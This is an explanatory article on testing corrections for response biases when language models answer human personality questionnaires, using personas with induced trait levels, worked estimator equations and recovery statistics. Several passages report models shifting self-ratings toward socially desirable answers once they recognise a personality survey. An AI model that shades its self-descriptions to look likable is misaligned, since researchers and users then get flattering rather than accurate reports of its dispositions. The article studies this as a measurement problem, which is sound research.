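# Validating bias corrections using language model personas with known induced traits

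## Why corrections to model questionnaires need a known answer

Researchers often try to describe a language model's character by giving it a personality or values questionnaire written for people. The model rates each statement with a number, and the researchers combine the numbers into a score. They use these scores to compare models, to look for risky dispositions, and to judge whether a model can stand in for human participants in a study. Answering habits that have little to do with personality distort the scores, and several groups have proposed corrections. These corrections are hard to test because nobody knows what a model's right score would be. One way to test them is to give the model a trait of known strength and see whether the corrected score matches it.

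Much of this work uses the Big Five, a standard description of human personality by five traits, or lasting tendencies: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is roughly a proneness to worry and distress. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give two example statements for measuring it, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Both are Likert items, which respondents rate on a graded scale, for example from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less, so that item is reverse-keyed. The researcher flips its score before averaging, counting a 5 as a 1 and a 4 as a 2.

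An anxious respondent might answer 4 and 2, and flipping the second answer gives 4 and 4, a high score. A respondent who agrees with everything answers 4 and 4, which becomes 4 and 2 and averages to a middling 3. On a questionnaire with only the first item, both would score 4 and look equally neurotic. The habit of agreeing is a response bias, a tendency to answer in a certain way for reasons other than the trait. A correction is a change to the questionnaire or its scoring that aims to remove such a bias. The raw score is the respondent's score before the correction, and the corrected score is the same respondent's score after it.

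### The biases a correction may target

| Response bias | What the answers look like | Kind of correction it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing regardless of content (acquiescence) | High ratings for "I worry about things" and for "I keep my cool" | Equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that blanket agreement cancels |
| Preferring a position or a label | Too many answers for the last option, or for whichever option carries the letter A | Flipped or shuffled options, and an average over the orders |
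| Extreme answering, or its opposite | Mostly 1s and 5s, or mostly 3s | A scoring model that estimates a respondent's use of the scale separately from the trait |
| Socially desirable responding | Ratings that shift toward what people approve of, whether or not they are accurate | Forced choice, a format in which the respondent compares statements, here equally flattering ones, instead of rating each alone |

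Some of these corrections use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's trait level from their pattern of answers and the properties of the items.

Language models don't necessarily share people's tendency to agree, even though they learn from human text. In the first broad check, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models and found that they generally failed to reproduce human biases and reacted to changes in the questions that don't affect people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested only for agreement, with five models and about 38,000 question variations. Each question about a legal text came in five forms, which were a choice between two options such as "valid" and "void", a plain yes/no question, and questions that began "do you agree", "don't you agree" and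 "do you disagree". In English, moving from the two-option form to the yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. In four of the five models, "no" also became more common under "do you disagree", where it signals agreement, so the models favored the word itself rather than disagreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and legal yes/no tasks differ considerably from personality items.

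The lean toward "no" does not hold for all models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, put 14,320 short logic questions to 29 models and found that most had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and others for "no". Meyer and colleagues found a similar split on personality items when they compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five inventory. The inventory has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items for neuroticism. People who rated one set high tended to rate the other low (a correlation of −0.82), while models that rated one set high tended to rate the other high too (+0.68). Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five of the models returned the same number for every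 item. Since some models leaned high and others low, a correction that deducted points for yes-saying from every model would make some scores worse.

Position and label effects are easier to demonstrate, because a researcher can reorder or relabel the options without changing their content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), models tended to pick the option labeled "A" on questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government survey. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 range, toward options listed later. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) replaced the digits 1 to 5 with Roman numerals, letters and arbitrary codes from x1 to x5. In most of their 13 small models, the choice of symbols and the wording of the task instruction shifted Big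 Five answers more than paraphrasing the item did.

Extreme answering has had less attention, and at least some current models have the opposite tendency. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compares models' values with those of Europeans, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and a Mistral model favored middle answers. As a baseline, the study includes an artificial respondent that always picks the center of the scale. This respondent has no opinions, so if it seems to match some social groups better than others, the difference can only come from how those groups use the scale.

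The best-known result on socially desirable responding comes from an earlier generation of models. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and varied how many items appeared in one prompt. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was about 1.2 standard deviations of the human population. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time. This bears on item transparency, which is how easily a respondent can tell from an item's wording which trait it measures. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed every item, GPT-4's shift shrank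 to about half a standard deviation, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain all of it.

Newer models can still make the same shift. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found it on all five traits in nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But their prompt told the models to make the best possible impression, so the result shows that Likert items allow the shift, not how far these models shift without being asked.

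### Why a changed score is not yet a better one

Suppose a researcher treats presenting one item at a time as a correction. GPT-4's agreeableness score then falls from 4.41 to 3.64, but the higher score might be the more accurate one. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha and colleagues think the shift likely stems from the last stage of training, in which people choose the responses they prefer. That training could teach a model to describe itself as agreeable, but it could also make the model agreeable. The corrected scores are also hard to interpret because all five of GPT-4's single-item scores lie between 2.87 and 3.64, near the midpoint of 3. Either a moderate character or a respondent whose answers carried almost no information would produce such scores.

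Social desirability is especially difficult to correct for because a respondent who wants to look good gives the same answers as one with a pleasant character. Both a calm respondent and one who wants to look good reject "I worry about things" and endorse "I keep my cool". Reverse-keyed items therefore give no protection, and Meyer and colleagues note that desirability would appear as trait in their analysis. The overlap extends beyond the Big Five. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, the main dimension on which models differed was substantially associated with social desirability. A correction should remove that dimension if it is all bias, but if part of it is a real difference between models, the correction would also remove some of what the questionnaires are meant to measure.

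A smaller bias is not sufficient evidence that a correction works. Okada and colleagues point out that a response format could bring socially desirable responding close to zero simply by making everyone's answers nearly the same. If every respondent scores 3, a questionnaire has no measurable bias, but it also measures nothing about the respondents. The results in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* are similarly ambiguous. Averaging over every order of the options removes the advantage of the letter "A", and after that adjustment the answers of base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) were spread almost evenly across the options. This is compatible with the models having no view on the questions, but also with the pull of the letter being so strong that a weaker preference about content hardly registered.

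Psychologists usually check next whether the items give consistent answers, as items that measure one trait should. For models this check can mislead, because a steady response bias makes answers consistent just as a trait would. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues obtained consistency coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96, where 0.7 is a common standard for adequacy. On balanced questionnaires the coefficients fell to around zero or below.

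In other settings, researchers have a reference to check against. Hasan and colleagues could identify a reflexive "yes" because each of their logic questions had a correct answer. Studies that use models as substitutes for survey participants can compare the models with the participants. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ranked models against the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees, and the ranking changed once they flipped the models' answers to 13 reverse-keyed items. No such reference exists for the default model, which answers with no persona, trait training or steering. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have stable dispositions at all. If they don't, there is no true level for a correction to uncover.

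### The induced-trait test

Induction supplies a reference by giving a model a specified trait level. There are three ways to do it:

- With an instruction, the researcher puts a persona, a character description such as that of an extremely anxious person, into the prompt and tells the model to answer as that character.
- With fine-tuning, the researcher continues the model's training on examples that express the trait, so that the tendency no longer depends on a description in the prompt.
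- With steering, the researcher adds a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it runs), to push its output toward the trait.

The researcher first chooses target trait levels, which serve as the known answers and need to span the scale. If every induced respondent were calm, a questionnaire that made everyone look calm would appear accurate. *FATE-5* (2026), a study of methods for controlling a model's Big Five traits, varies the target for one trait from 0 to 100 while keeping the other four at 50.

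Next the researcher induces the targets, so that a single model yields many respondents, each with its own known level. A manipulation check helps here, meaning evidence from outside the questionnaire under test that the induction changed the model as intended. Without one, a gap between score and target could come from either faulty scoring or a failed induction. *FATE-5* uses questionnaire scores to judge methods of induction. A test of a correction instead takes the induced level as given and uses it to judge the scores, so the same scores cannot also serve as evidence that the induction worked.

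The induced respondents then fill in the questionnaire under conditions that produce the bias. Without the bias, the correction has nothing to remove, so a good result is weak evidence that it works. Some biases, such as the preference for later options, appear on their own. Others may have to be triggered by putting many items in one prompt or, as in the experiment by Okada and colleagues, by telling the model to make a good impression.

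The researcher now computes a raw and a corrected score for every respondent. If the correction changes only the scoring, both scores can come from the same answers. If it changes the questionnaire itself, as forced choice does, each respondent has to answer both versions. The scores may then be harder to compare, because the versions can differ in length or in how much information each answer provides.

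Last, the researcher compares the raw and corrected scores with the target levels. Recovery is how closely the scores match those levels across the induced respondents, and the correction gains support if it improves recovery. If the bias shrinks but recovery gets worse, the correction has removed some of the trait along with the bias. Schwager and colleagues give a related reason for varying the trait as well as the prompt. An experiment that only reorders options or rewords instructions can measure how far answers move, but it cannot show whether that movement is large relative to the psychological signal, because the signal never changes. Their own experiment varies the signal by using five personas. Those personas have no target levels, though, so the experiment compares the sizes of the persona and prompt effects but does not test whether any score is right.

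Some studies check only the direction of change. *MindShift* (2025) used prompts to push Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models up or down on scales of the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory, and the scores of the large instruction-tuned models moved in the expected direction in 95% to 100% of cases. A scale that failed this test would be useless, but a questionnaire that scored every respondent a full point too high would still pass it.

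## What a recovery test measures, with worked numbers

Every correction relies on an assumption about how respondents arrive at their answers. A recovery test checks that assumption on respondents whose correct scores the experimenter knows. Meyer and colleagues write their assumption as an equation, so a reader can derive their correction by hand and find the cases where it fails.

### From one answer to a corrected score

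The equation describes a single answer to a single Likert item:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

The midpoint m is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and θ (theta) is the respondent's trait level on that same scale. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so a respondent above the midpoint answers high on forward-keyed items and low on reverse-keyed ones. The bias b shifts every answer by the same amount, toward high numbers if it is positive and toward low numbers if it is negative. The error is whatever else affects a single answer, and it averages out over many items.

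A respondent with a neuroticism level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would average 3 + (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 3 − (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 2.5 on reverse-keyed items. The bias raises both averages by half a point, while the trait raises the first and lowers the second.

If F is the forward average and R the reverse average, the equation gives F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting R from F removes b and leaves 2θ − 2m. Solving for θ gives the corrected score, m + (F − R)/2. In the example, this is 3 + (4.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4.0, the respondent's true level. The bias is (F + R)/2 − m = 0.5.

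Ordinary scoring flips the reverse-keyed answers, so 2.5 becomes 3.5, and then averages all the items. If half the items are reverse-keyed, the raw score is the average of 4.5 and 3.5, which is 4.0 and already correct. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* describes this property of the Big Five Inventory-2, which has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on every scale. The correction matters on unbalanced questionnaires. With eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones, the raw score is 4.3, and with forward-keyed items alone it is 4.5. On the nearly balanced neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used, it is 4.05. On a perfectly balanced questionnaire, the raw and corrected scores are identical however strong the bias is, so comparing them can't show whether the correction works.

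The derivation also assumes that the bias shifts answers equally on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on shortening a personality questionnaire, calls this assumption improbable, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation and people's tendency to agree may be different for negated statements. If the shift in the example were 0.5 on forward-keyed items and only 0.2 on reverse-keyed ones, the averages would be 4.5 and 2.2 and the corrected score would be 4.15. To check whether negation could explain their own results, Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and the correlations between forward and reverse averages changed by no more than 0.08.

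The ends of the scale cause a different error. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and a bias of 1 should average 5.5 on forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. The forward average is therefore at most 5, the reverse average is 2.5, and the corrected score is at most 4.25. Strongly biased respondents with extreme traits can thus get corrected scores that are too close to the middle. In the extreme case, a respondent that gives one constant answer, as five of Meyer and colleagues' models did, has F = R and gets a corrected score of 3 whatever its trait level. A test with a single target level of 3 would count that as a perfect recovery.

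### What the estimator shows about default models

The same equation lets us divide the differences between respondents into trait and bias. Differences in trait move F and R in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If trait and bias vary independently, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so it is positive when bias varies more and negative when trait does. If the correlation between F and R is ρ, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. The neuroticism correlations are +0.68 for models and −0.82 for people, so bias accounts for 84% of the variation among models and 9% among people. The same calculation for all five traits gives the ranges reported earlier, 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

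Meyer and colleagues also tested whether more capable models are less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models, which have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models had slightly smaller biases, but the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models did better. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about double the median person's on openness and extraversion. The researchers acknowledge that ten models are too few for firm conclusions and treat these results as descriptive.

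They did not use induced traits. They treated each model as one respondent in its default state, reasoning that a deployed model's default behavior matters most for how people use it. This is a reasonable choice for describing models, but it leaves one result ambiguous. After the correction, the models' trait scores clustered near 3, which could be because the models differ very little or because the questionnaire can't detect their differences. Inducing neuroticism at 2, 3 and 4 in a single model would help distinguish these explanations. If the corrected scores followed the targets, the questionnaire could detect the trait in that model, and the clustering would more likely reflect similar models. If the scores stayed near 3, either the questionnaire or the induction would have failed.

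This kind of test could also assess a correction that Meyer and colleagues propose but have not tried, which is to reverse the response scale on half the items, so that 5 means "very accurate" on some and "very inaccurate" on others. This would spare researchers the work of writing reverse-keyed items. Reversing the scale on every item did not remove the pattern.

The equation treats everything besides trait and bias as noise, which may be too simple for language models. *Machine individuality* (2026) compares models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including pleasantness, arousal and morality. Between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variation came from a particular model's reactions to particular words, beyond what the models agreed on and any general lean toward high or low ratings. These are ratings of words, not self-descriptions, so the size of the effect for personality items is unknown. If each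 model has its own stable reactions to individual items, asking the same items again would not average those reactions out. A careful test would then repeat the comparison on a second set of items for the same trait.

### Why the test must contain the right bias

The balanced-key correction recovers the trait exactly in the first example because the only distortion there is the one it is meant to remove. Suppose instead that the respondent has no lean toward high or low numbers (b = 0) but answers as if its neuroticism were 3 when it is 4, which makes it look calmer and shifts θ by −1. The forward average is 3 + (3 − 3) = 3, and the reverse average is also 3. The corrected score is 3, one point too low, and the estimated bias is (3 + 3)/2 − 3 = 0.

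These are the answers a respondent whose neuroticism really is 3 would give, and the raw score is also 3. With a push of −1 and a bias of 0.5, both averages are 3.5. The formula correctly estimates the bias as 0.5 but still returns a trait score of 3.

The correction also fails to remove extreme answering. A respondent who exaggerates every departure from the midpoint by half would turn a level of 4 into answers averaging 4.5 and 1.5, and the corrected score would be 4.5. Meyer and colleagues note that their equation leaves out extreme and midpoint responding, and that adding them would place further demands on the questionnaire's design.

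A recovery test has to inject the bias that the correction is meant to remove. If a researcher varied how strongly induced respondents lean toward agreement, the balanced-key formula would do very well, but that result would support it only as a remedy for agreement bias. The same formula would fail a test in which some respondents try to make a good impression. The strength of the injected bias should also differ between respondents. If every respondent answers half a point too high, their order does not change, and a researcher who looks only at order will find nothing in the raw scores to correct.

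Simulated people allow a clean version of this experiment. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) generated answers to questionnaires with equal numbers of positively and negatively worded items. They then altered some of the answers of 40% of the respondents in one of three ways. To simulate carelessness, they reversed answers to negatively worded items, as if the respondent had missed the negative wording. To simulate the difficulty people have judging statements that contradict their own traits, they reversed answers to those statements. To simulate agreement bias, they moved answers toward "agree".

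The correction under test, random intercept item factor analysis, adds one number per respondent to the scoring model. Like b, this number represents how high that person answers across all items regardless of content. The correction greatly improved the model's fit to the answers. Under the heaviest carelessness, a standard fit index, on which 0.90 is acceptable and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.51 without the extra term and nearly 1 with it. But the corrected scores were no closer than the uncorrected ones to the scores that the same simulated people had before the tampering. For carelessness, the average correlation with those clean scores was 0.93 without the correction and 0.90 with it. For agreement bias, it was 0.95 both ways, probably in part because the balanced wording had already canceled most of the bias.

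Some of the damage was impossible to undo, because at the heaviest level of carelessness an affected respondent had reversed every negatively worded answer. The two halves of the questionnaire then implied opposite traits, and nothing in the answers showed which half was right. Among those respondents, the correlation with the clean scores was 0.19 without the correction and 0.01 with it, because the extra term meant to absorb the bias tracked the trait instead. Nieto and colleagues found little practical difference on real data either. Among 329 Chilean undergraduates, scores on a scale of study effort predicted grades about equally well with the correction (a coefficient of 0.374) and without it (0.383), although the corrected model again fitted much better.

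### Measuring recovery

Researchers who build mathematical models of behavior routinely run a similar check called parameter recovery. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* advises simulating data from known parameter values, fitting the model to those data, and comparing the fitted values with the known ones. Ideally, the two correlate strongly and the fitted values are not systematically too high or too low. The guide also recommends plotting the fitted values against the known ones, because a single correlation coefficient can hide a range in which recovery fails.

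Correlation alone is a poor summary because it does not depend on the level or spread of the scores. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats per minute too high but correlates perfectly with an accurate monitor. The table applies four invented scoring methods to three respondents with target levels of 2, 3 and 4. The slope is the change in score for each one-point change in target, ideally 1. The average error keeps plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel, while the average size of error ignores the signs.

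| Scoring method | Scores for targets 2, 3, 4 | Correlation | Slope | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too high | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squeezed together | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.1 | +0.50 | 0.77 |
| Everyone in the middle | 3, 3, 3 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Noisy but close | 2.4, 2.6, 4.2 | 0.91 | 0.9 | +0.07 | 0.33 |

The noisy method is clearly the best, yet it has the lowest correlation of the three methods that have one. Average error can also mislead on its own, because giving everyone a 3 yields an average error of zero. That useless method also has a smaller average size of error than the squeezed one, which at least puts the respondents in the right order. A researcher needs the correlation, the slope and the error together.

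Squeezed scores are easy to miss. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* shows two raters whose scores have a rank correlation of 0.94, although one rates low cases higher and high cases lower than the other does. The pattern is hard to see when one rater's scores are plotted against the other's, but clear in a Bland–Altman plot, which plots the difference between the two scores against their average. For a recovery test, the equivalent is to plot each respondent's error against its target.

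Level and slope are meaningful only if scores and targets are on the same scale. An instruction such as "you are very anxious" does not specify a number. A target of 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 becomes a 4 on a five-point scale only if the researcher assumes that the endpoints of the two scales match, and that assumption may account for part of any average error. Scores from item response models, including those for forced choice, usually have an arbitrary zero and unit. Researchers often standardize scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to compare them, but standardizing both scores and targets hides the same errors of level and spread that a correlation misses.

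A recovery test should also look at traits that the experimenter did not change. Suppose the neuroticism target rises from 2 to 4 while the agreeableness target stays at 3. If the agreeableness score falls from 3.3 to 2.7, neuroticism is leaking into it at a rate of −0.3 points per point of the neuroticism target. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends a similar check of whether fitted values correlate when the values used to simulate the data do not. In a simulation, such a correlation comes from the fitting procedure or the design of the experiment. With a language model it could also come from the induction, because a description of a very anxious person may really make the model less warm. Comparing the leakage in the raw and corrected scores removes some of this ambiguity, because both sets of scores come from the same induced respondents. If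 leakage goes up after a correction, the correction is the likely cause.

The raw score is the right baseline for every other measure too. For carelessness, Nieto and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.90 between corrected scores and the right answers, which is high but lower than the 0.93 for uncorrected scores.

### Weak induction and wide personas

A questionnaire can only measure the trait levels the model actually acquired, which may differ from the targets. Suppose the target and actual levels correlate at 0.8, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.81, meaning that 81% of the variance in its scores comes from the actual trait level and the rest is noise. The scores then correlate with the actual levels at √0.81 = 0.9. If the induction errors are unrelated to the noise in the answers, the two correlations multiply, and the scores correlate with the targets at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

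A perfect questionnaire would do only slightly better, at 0.80. This ceiling applies to both raw and corrected scores, so comparing them is still fair, but the absolute correlation depends as much on the induction as on the questionnaire. A researcher with a good manipulation check could estimate the 0.8 separately and divide it out. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated. If the persona description repeats the wording of the items, a model can match its answers to the description directly, and the correlation can exceed the ceiling even though the questionnaire measures the trait no better.

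Weak induction is a harder problem because it can give a worse scoring method the better slope. If the model moves only half as far as the experimenter asks, targets of 2, 3 and 4 produce actual levels of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A questionnaire that measured those levels exactly would have a slope of 0.5 and would appear to compress the differences. A faulty scoring method that doubled every distance from the midpoint would return 2, 3 and 4 and look perfect. The raw score would not help to expose this error, which could only be detected with separate evidence of how far the model moved.

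The correlation between a questionnaire's scores and the true trait levels also depends on how much the true levels vary. Suppose the scores are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then the standard deviation of the true levels divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For personas whose true levels have a standard deviation of 1, it is 1/√(1 + 0.25), or about 0.89. For default models whose true levels have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.37. The errors are the same size in both cases, but the questionnaire ranks the personas well and the default models badly.

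The statisticians Bland and Altman made this point about measuring instruments in general. As *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring* summarizes it, any two methods for measuring the same property will correlate well on samples in which that property varies widely, so the correlation does not show that they agree. The spread of the property also changes the share of variation due to bias. If the errors of 0.5 came from a response bias, they would account for 86% of the variation among the default models and 20% among the personas. An experimenter could therefore make a questionnaire look almost free of bias just by choosing personas whose traits differ widely.

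A wide spread also makes the benefit of a correction look smaller. If a correction reduced the errors from 0.5 to 0.3, the correlation would rise from 0.89 to 0.96 for the personas and from 0.37 to 0.55 for the default models.

The usual advice from parameter recovery is to match the simulated values to the range found in real data, or to simulate as wide a range as possible if that range is unknown. Default models fall between these cases, because the estimates that Meyer and colleagues obtained suggest a narrow range around the midpoint, provided that the questionnaire can detect the trait at all. It is therefore sensible to test both a wide and a narrow range. Targets across the whole scale reveal squeezing and trouble near the ends, while closely spaced targets show whether the questionnaire can distinguish respondents who differ as little as default models may. Reporting the error in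 scale points also helps, because it does not depend on the spread of the personas.

### Does a recovered score measure the trait?

All of this assumes that a score that follows an induced trait level measures the trait. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, make this assumption precise by defining a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They contrast this with the prevailing theory of validity, which they describe as more concerned with meaning and correlation than with existence and causation.

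A researcher who relies on correlation might check whether two neuroticism questionnaires give similar scores. If most items on both are forward-keyed, a tendency to choose high numbers would make the scores agree even if neither questionnaire measured neuroticism. The causal account calls for changing the attribute and checking whether the score changes with it. This is difficult to do with people, few of whom would volunteer to be made permanently more neurotic. With a language model, an experimenter can change the instructions or train it further and return to the original afterward, so manipulating the trait is a natural test of the causal condition.

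The objection is that an induction may change the answers without changing the attribute. An instruction to answer as an anxious person could make the model more anxious, in whatever sense a model can be, and the answers would follow from that. It could also simply specify which answers to give, like turning a kitchen scale's dial to one kilogram instead of putting a one-kilogram weight on it. Recovery could be equally good in both cases, and so could the improvement from a correction. Better scoring cannot distinguish the two cases, because they differ in how the answers were produced. Distinguishing them takes a manipulation check, such as looking for a change in how the model writes or decides when nobody has asked it to describe itself.

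The objection is weaker against some uses of the test than others. A model playing a part is enough to test whether a correction removes agreement bias without distorting the rest of the answers, as long as the part determines what the unbiased answers would be. Nieto and colleagues used simulated respondents, which have no attributes at all, and still showed that a popular correction fails to recover scores. But to claim that the questionnaire measures neuroticism in models, a researcher needs the induction to have changed something that can properly be called neuroticism. Whether default models meet Borsboom and colleagues' other condition, that the attribute exists, also remains open, because inducing a trait shows at most that the questionnaire can detect it in models where it has been induced.

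In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a trait can cause differences between people without the same relation holding within any one person, and that conclusions about individuals need a model of processes at the individual level. Recovery tests have the reverse problem. They usually vary the trait within one model, while many of the questionnaire's users want to compare models. Scores can follow the targets closely in each of two models and still not be comparable between them. If a target of 4 produced a corrected score of 4.1 in one model and 3.4 in another, a difference of 0.7 between the two models in their default state might not reflect any difference in trait. Running the same targets through several models would show how large such offsets are, although part of each offset could come from how readily a model takes on the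 induced trait.

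## Personas written to a stated trait level

A recovery test needs personas at several trait levels, so the description must contain something the researcher can adjust to raise or lower the trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme with nine levels per trait. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

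### How an instruction sets a level

The scheme starts from a published list of opposite adjectives that mark the two ends of each Big Five trait. Serapio-García and colleagues adapted the list, and a trained psychometrician added words to fill gaps, bringing the total to 104 adjectives. For neuroticism, the pairs include "relaxed" and "tense", "calm" and "angry", and "emotionally stable" and "emotionally unstable".

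Intensity words like those on rating scales set the trait level. Level 1 uses "extremely" before each adjective for the low end of the trait, level 2 uses "very", level 3 uses the adjective alone and level 4 uses "a bit". Level 5 is neutral ("neither relaxed nor tense"), and levels 6 to 9 use the high-end adjectives, from "a bit" to "extremely". The adjectives for one trait form a single first-person sentence, and a researcher can set several traits by writing a sentence for each. Researchers can create many different respondents at the same level by adding a few everyday facts, such as a liking for gardening. The prompt also tells the model to respond as the person described, and then presents a questionnaire item with its rating scale.

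Here is an invented pair of descriptions, with neuroticism at levels 6 and 9 and agreeableness held at level 5:

> Answer as this person: "I work in a bakery and have two cats. I'm a bit tense, a bit nervous and a bit irritable. I'm neither unkind nor kind."

> Answer as this person: "I work in a bakery and have two cats. I'm extremely tense, extremely nervous and extremely irritable. I'm neither unkind nor kind."

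For the item "I worry about things", a model playing the "a bit tense" character (level 6) might answer 4, and one playing the "extremely tense" character (level 9) should answer 5. If the nine levels are evenly spaced along the five-point scale, level 6 corresponds to a score of 3.5 and level 9 to a score of 5. But the step from "a bit tense" to "tense" may not equal the step from "very tense" to "extremely tense". Serapio-García and colleagues therefore used a rank correlation, which measures how consistently scores rise with the level, regardless of how far they rise.

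*SAC* (2025) grades traits on five levels, each with its own set of adjectives. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) states the level as a number, and questionnaire scores mostly correlated above 0.85 with the assigned numbers. But for openness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the correlation was 0.486 when the prompt described the traits only in general terms, compared with 0.823 when it spelled out the narrower facets of each trait.

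### How far the scores followed the levels

Serapio-García and colleagues began with 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, none of which is current. Six were base models, and the other twelve had further training in following instructions. The base models did not go on to the trait-level test. Their scores for the same trait on two Big Five questionnaires barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.05 on average), so a change in either score would have meant little.

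Each of the twelve models answered as 2,250 characters, made by combining 45 profiles (five traits at nine levels) with 50 short biographies. Each profile mentioned only one trait. Every character rated the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire, and the model saw each item on its own.

In eleven of the twelve models, the rank correlation between prompted level and score was at least 0.80 when averaged over the traits. In GPT-4o, the correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.96 to 0.98. Llama 2-Chat 7B was the exception, with an average of 0.75 and only 0.56 for openness.

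These correlations also help show whether the models expressed the middle levels or jumped between extremes. If a model gave one low score to every character at levels 1 to 4 and one high score to everyone at levels 5 to 9, the rank correlation would still be 0.87. With a separate middle score for level 5, it would be 0.91. GPT-4o's correlations therefore require more than three steps, and the plotted scores of one 62-billion-parameter PaLM model (Flan-PaLMChilla) climb level by level. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlation of 0.81 for neuroticism does not rule out a jump between extremes.

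Some models with high correlations used only part of the scale. Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of 0.80 for extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 at the lowest level to 3.10 at the highest. Across the five traits, its scores moved by an average of 0.78 points out of a possible 4, a slope of about 0.2. GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.97 for openness, but its "extremely" open characters had a median score of 3.38, not far above the midpoint. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o moved the farthest, by averages of 3.67 and 3.54 points.

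Traits that the prompt did not mention mostly remained stable. In Flan-PaLMChilla, median openness stayed near 3.00 whichever other trait the researchers varied, and extraversion and agreeableness were similarly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism changed more, though less than when the prompt targeted them. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas from questionnaire profiles, and the traits that the researchers did not alter stayed close to their starting values.

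Setting all five traits in one prompt was much harder. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this with only the lowest and highest level of each trait, which gives 32 combinations, and paired each combination with the 50 biographies. The table compares the neuroticism results from both experiments.

| Model | Rank correlation, neuroticism alone | Median score at lowest and highest level, neuroticism alone | Median score at lowest and highest level, all five traits set |
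|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.96 | 1.15 and 4.77 | 1.88 and 4.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 1.27 and 4.60 | 2.08 and 4.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 1.52 and 4.33 | 2.80 and 4.20 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.95 | 1.45 and 4.46 | 2.92 and 3.85 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.94 | 1.70 and 4.28 | 3.79 and 4.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 1.84 and 3.74 | 2.76 and 3.36 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.72 | 2.97 and 3.50 | 3.15 and 3.43 |

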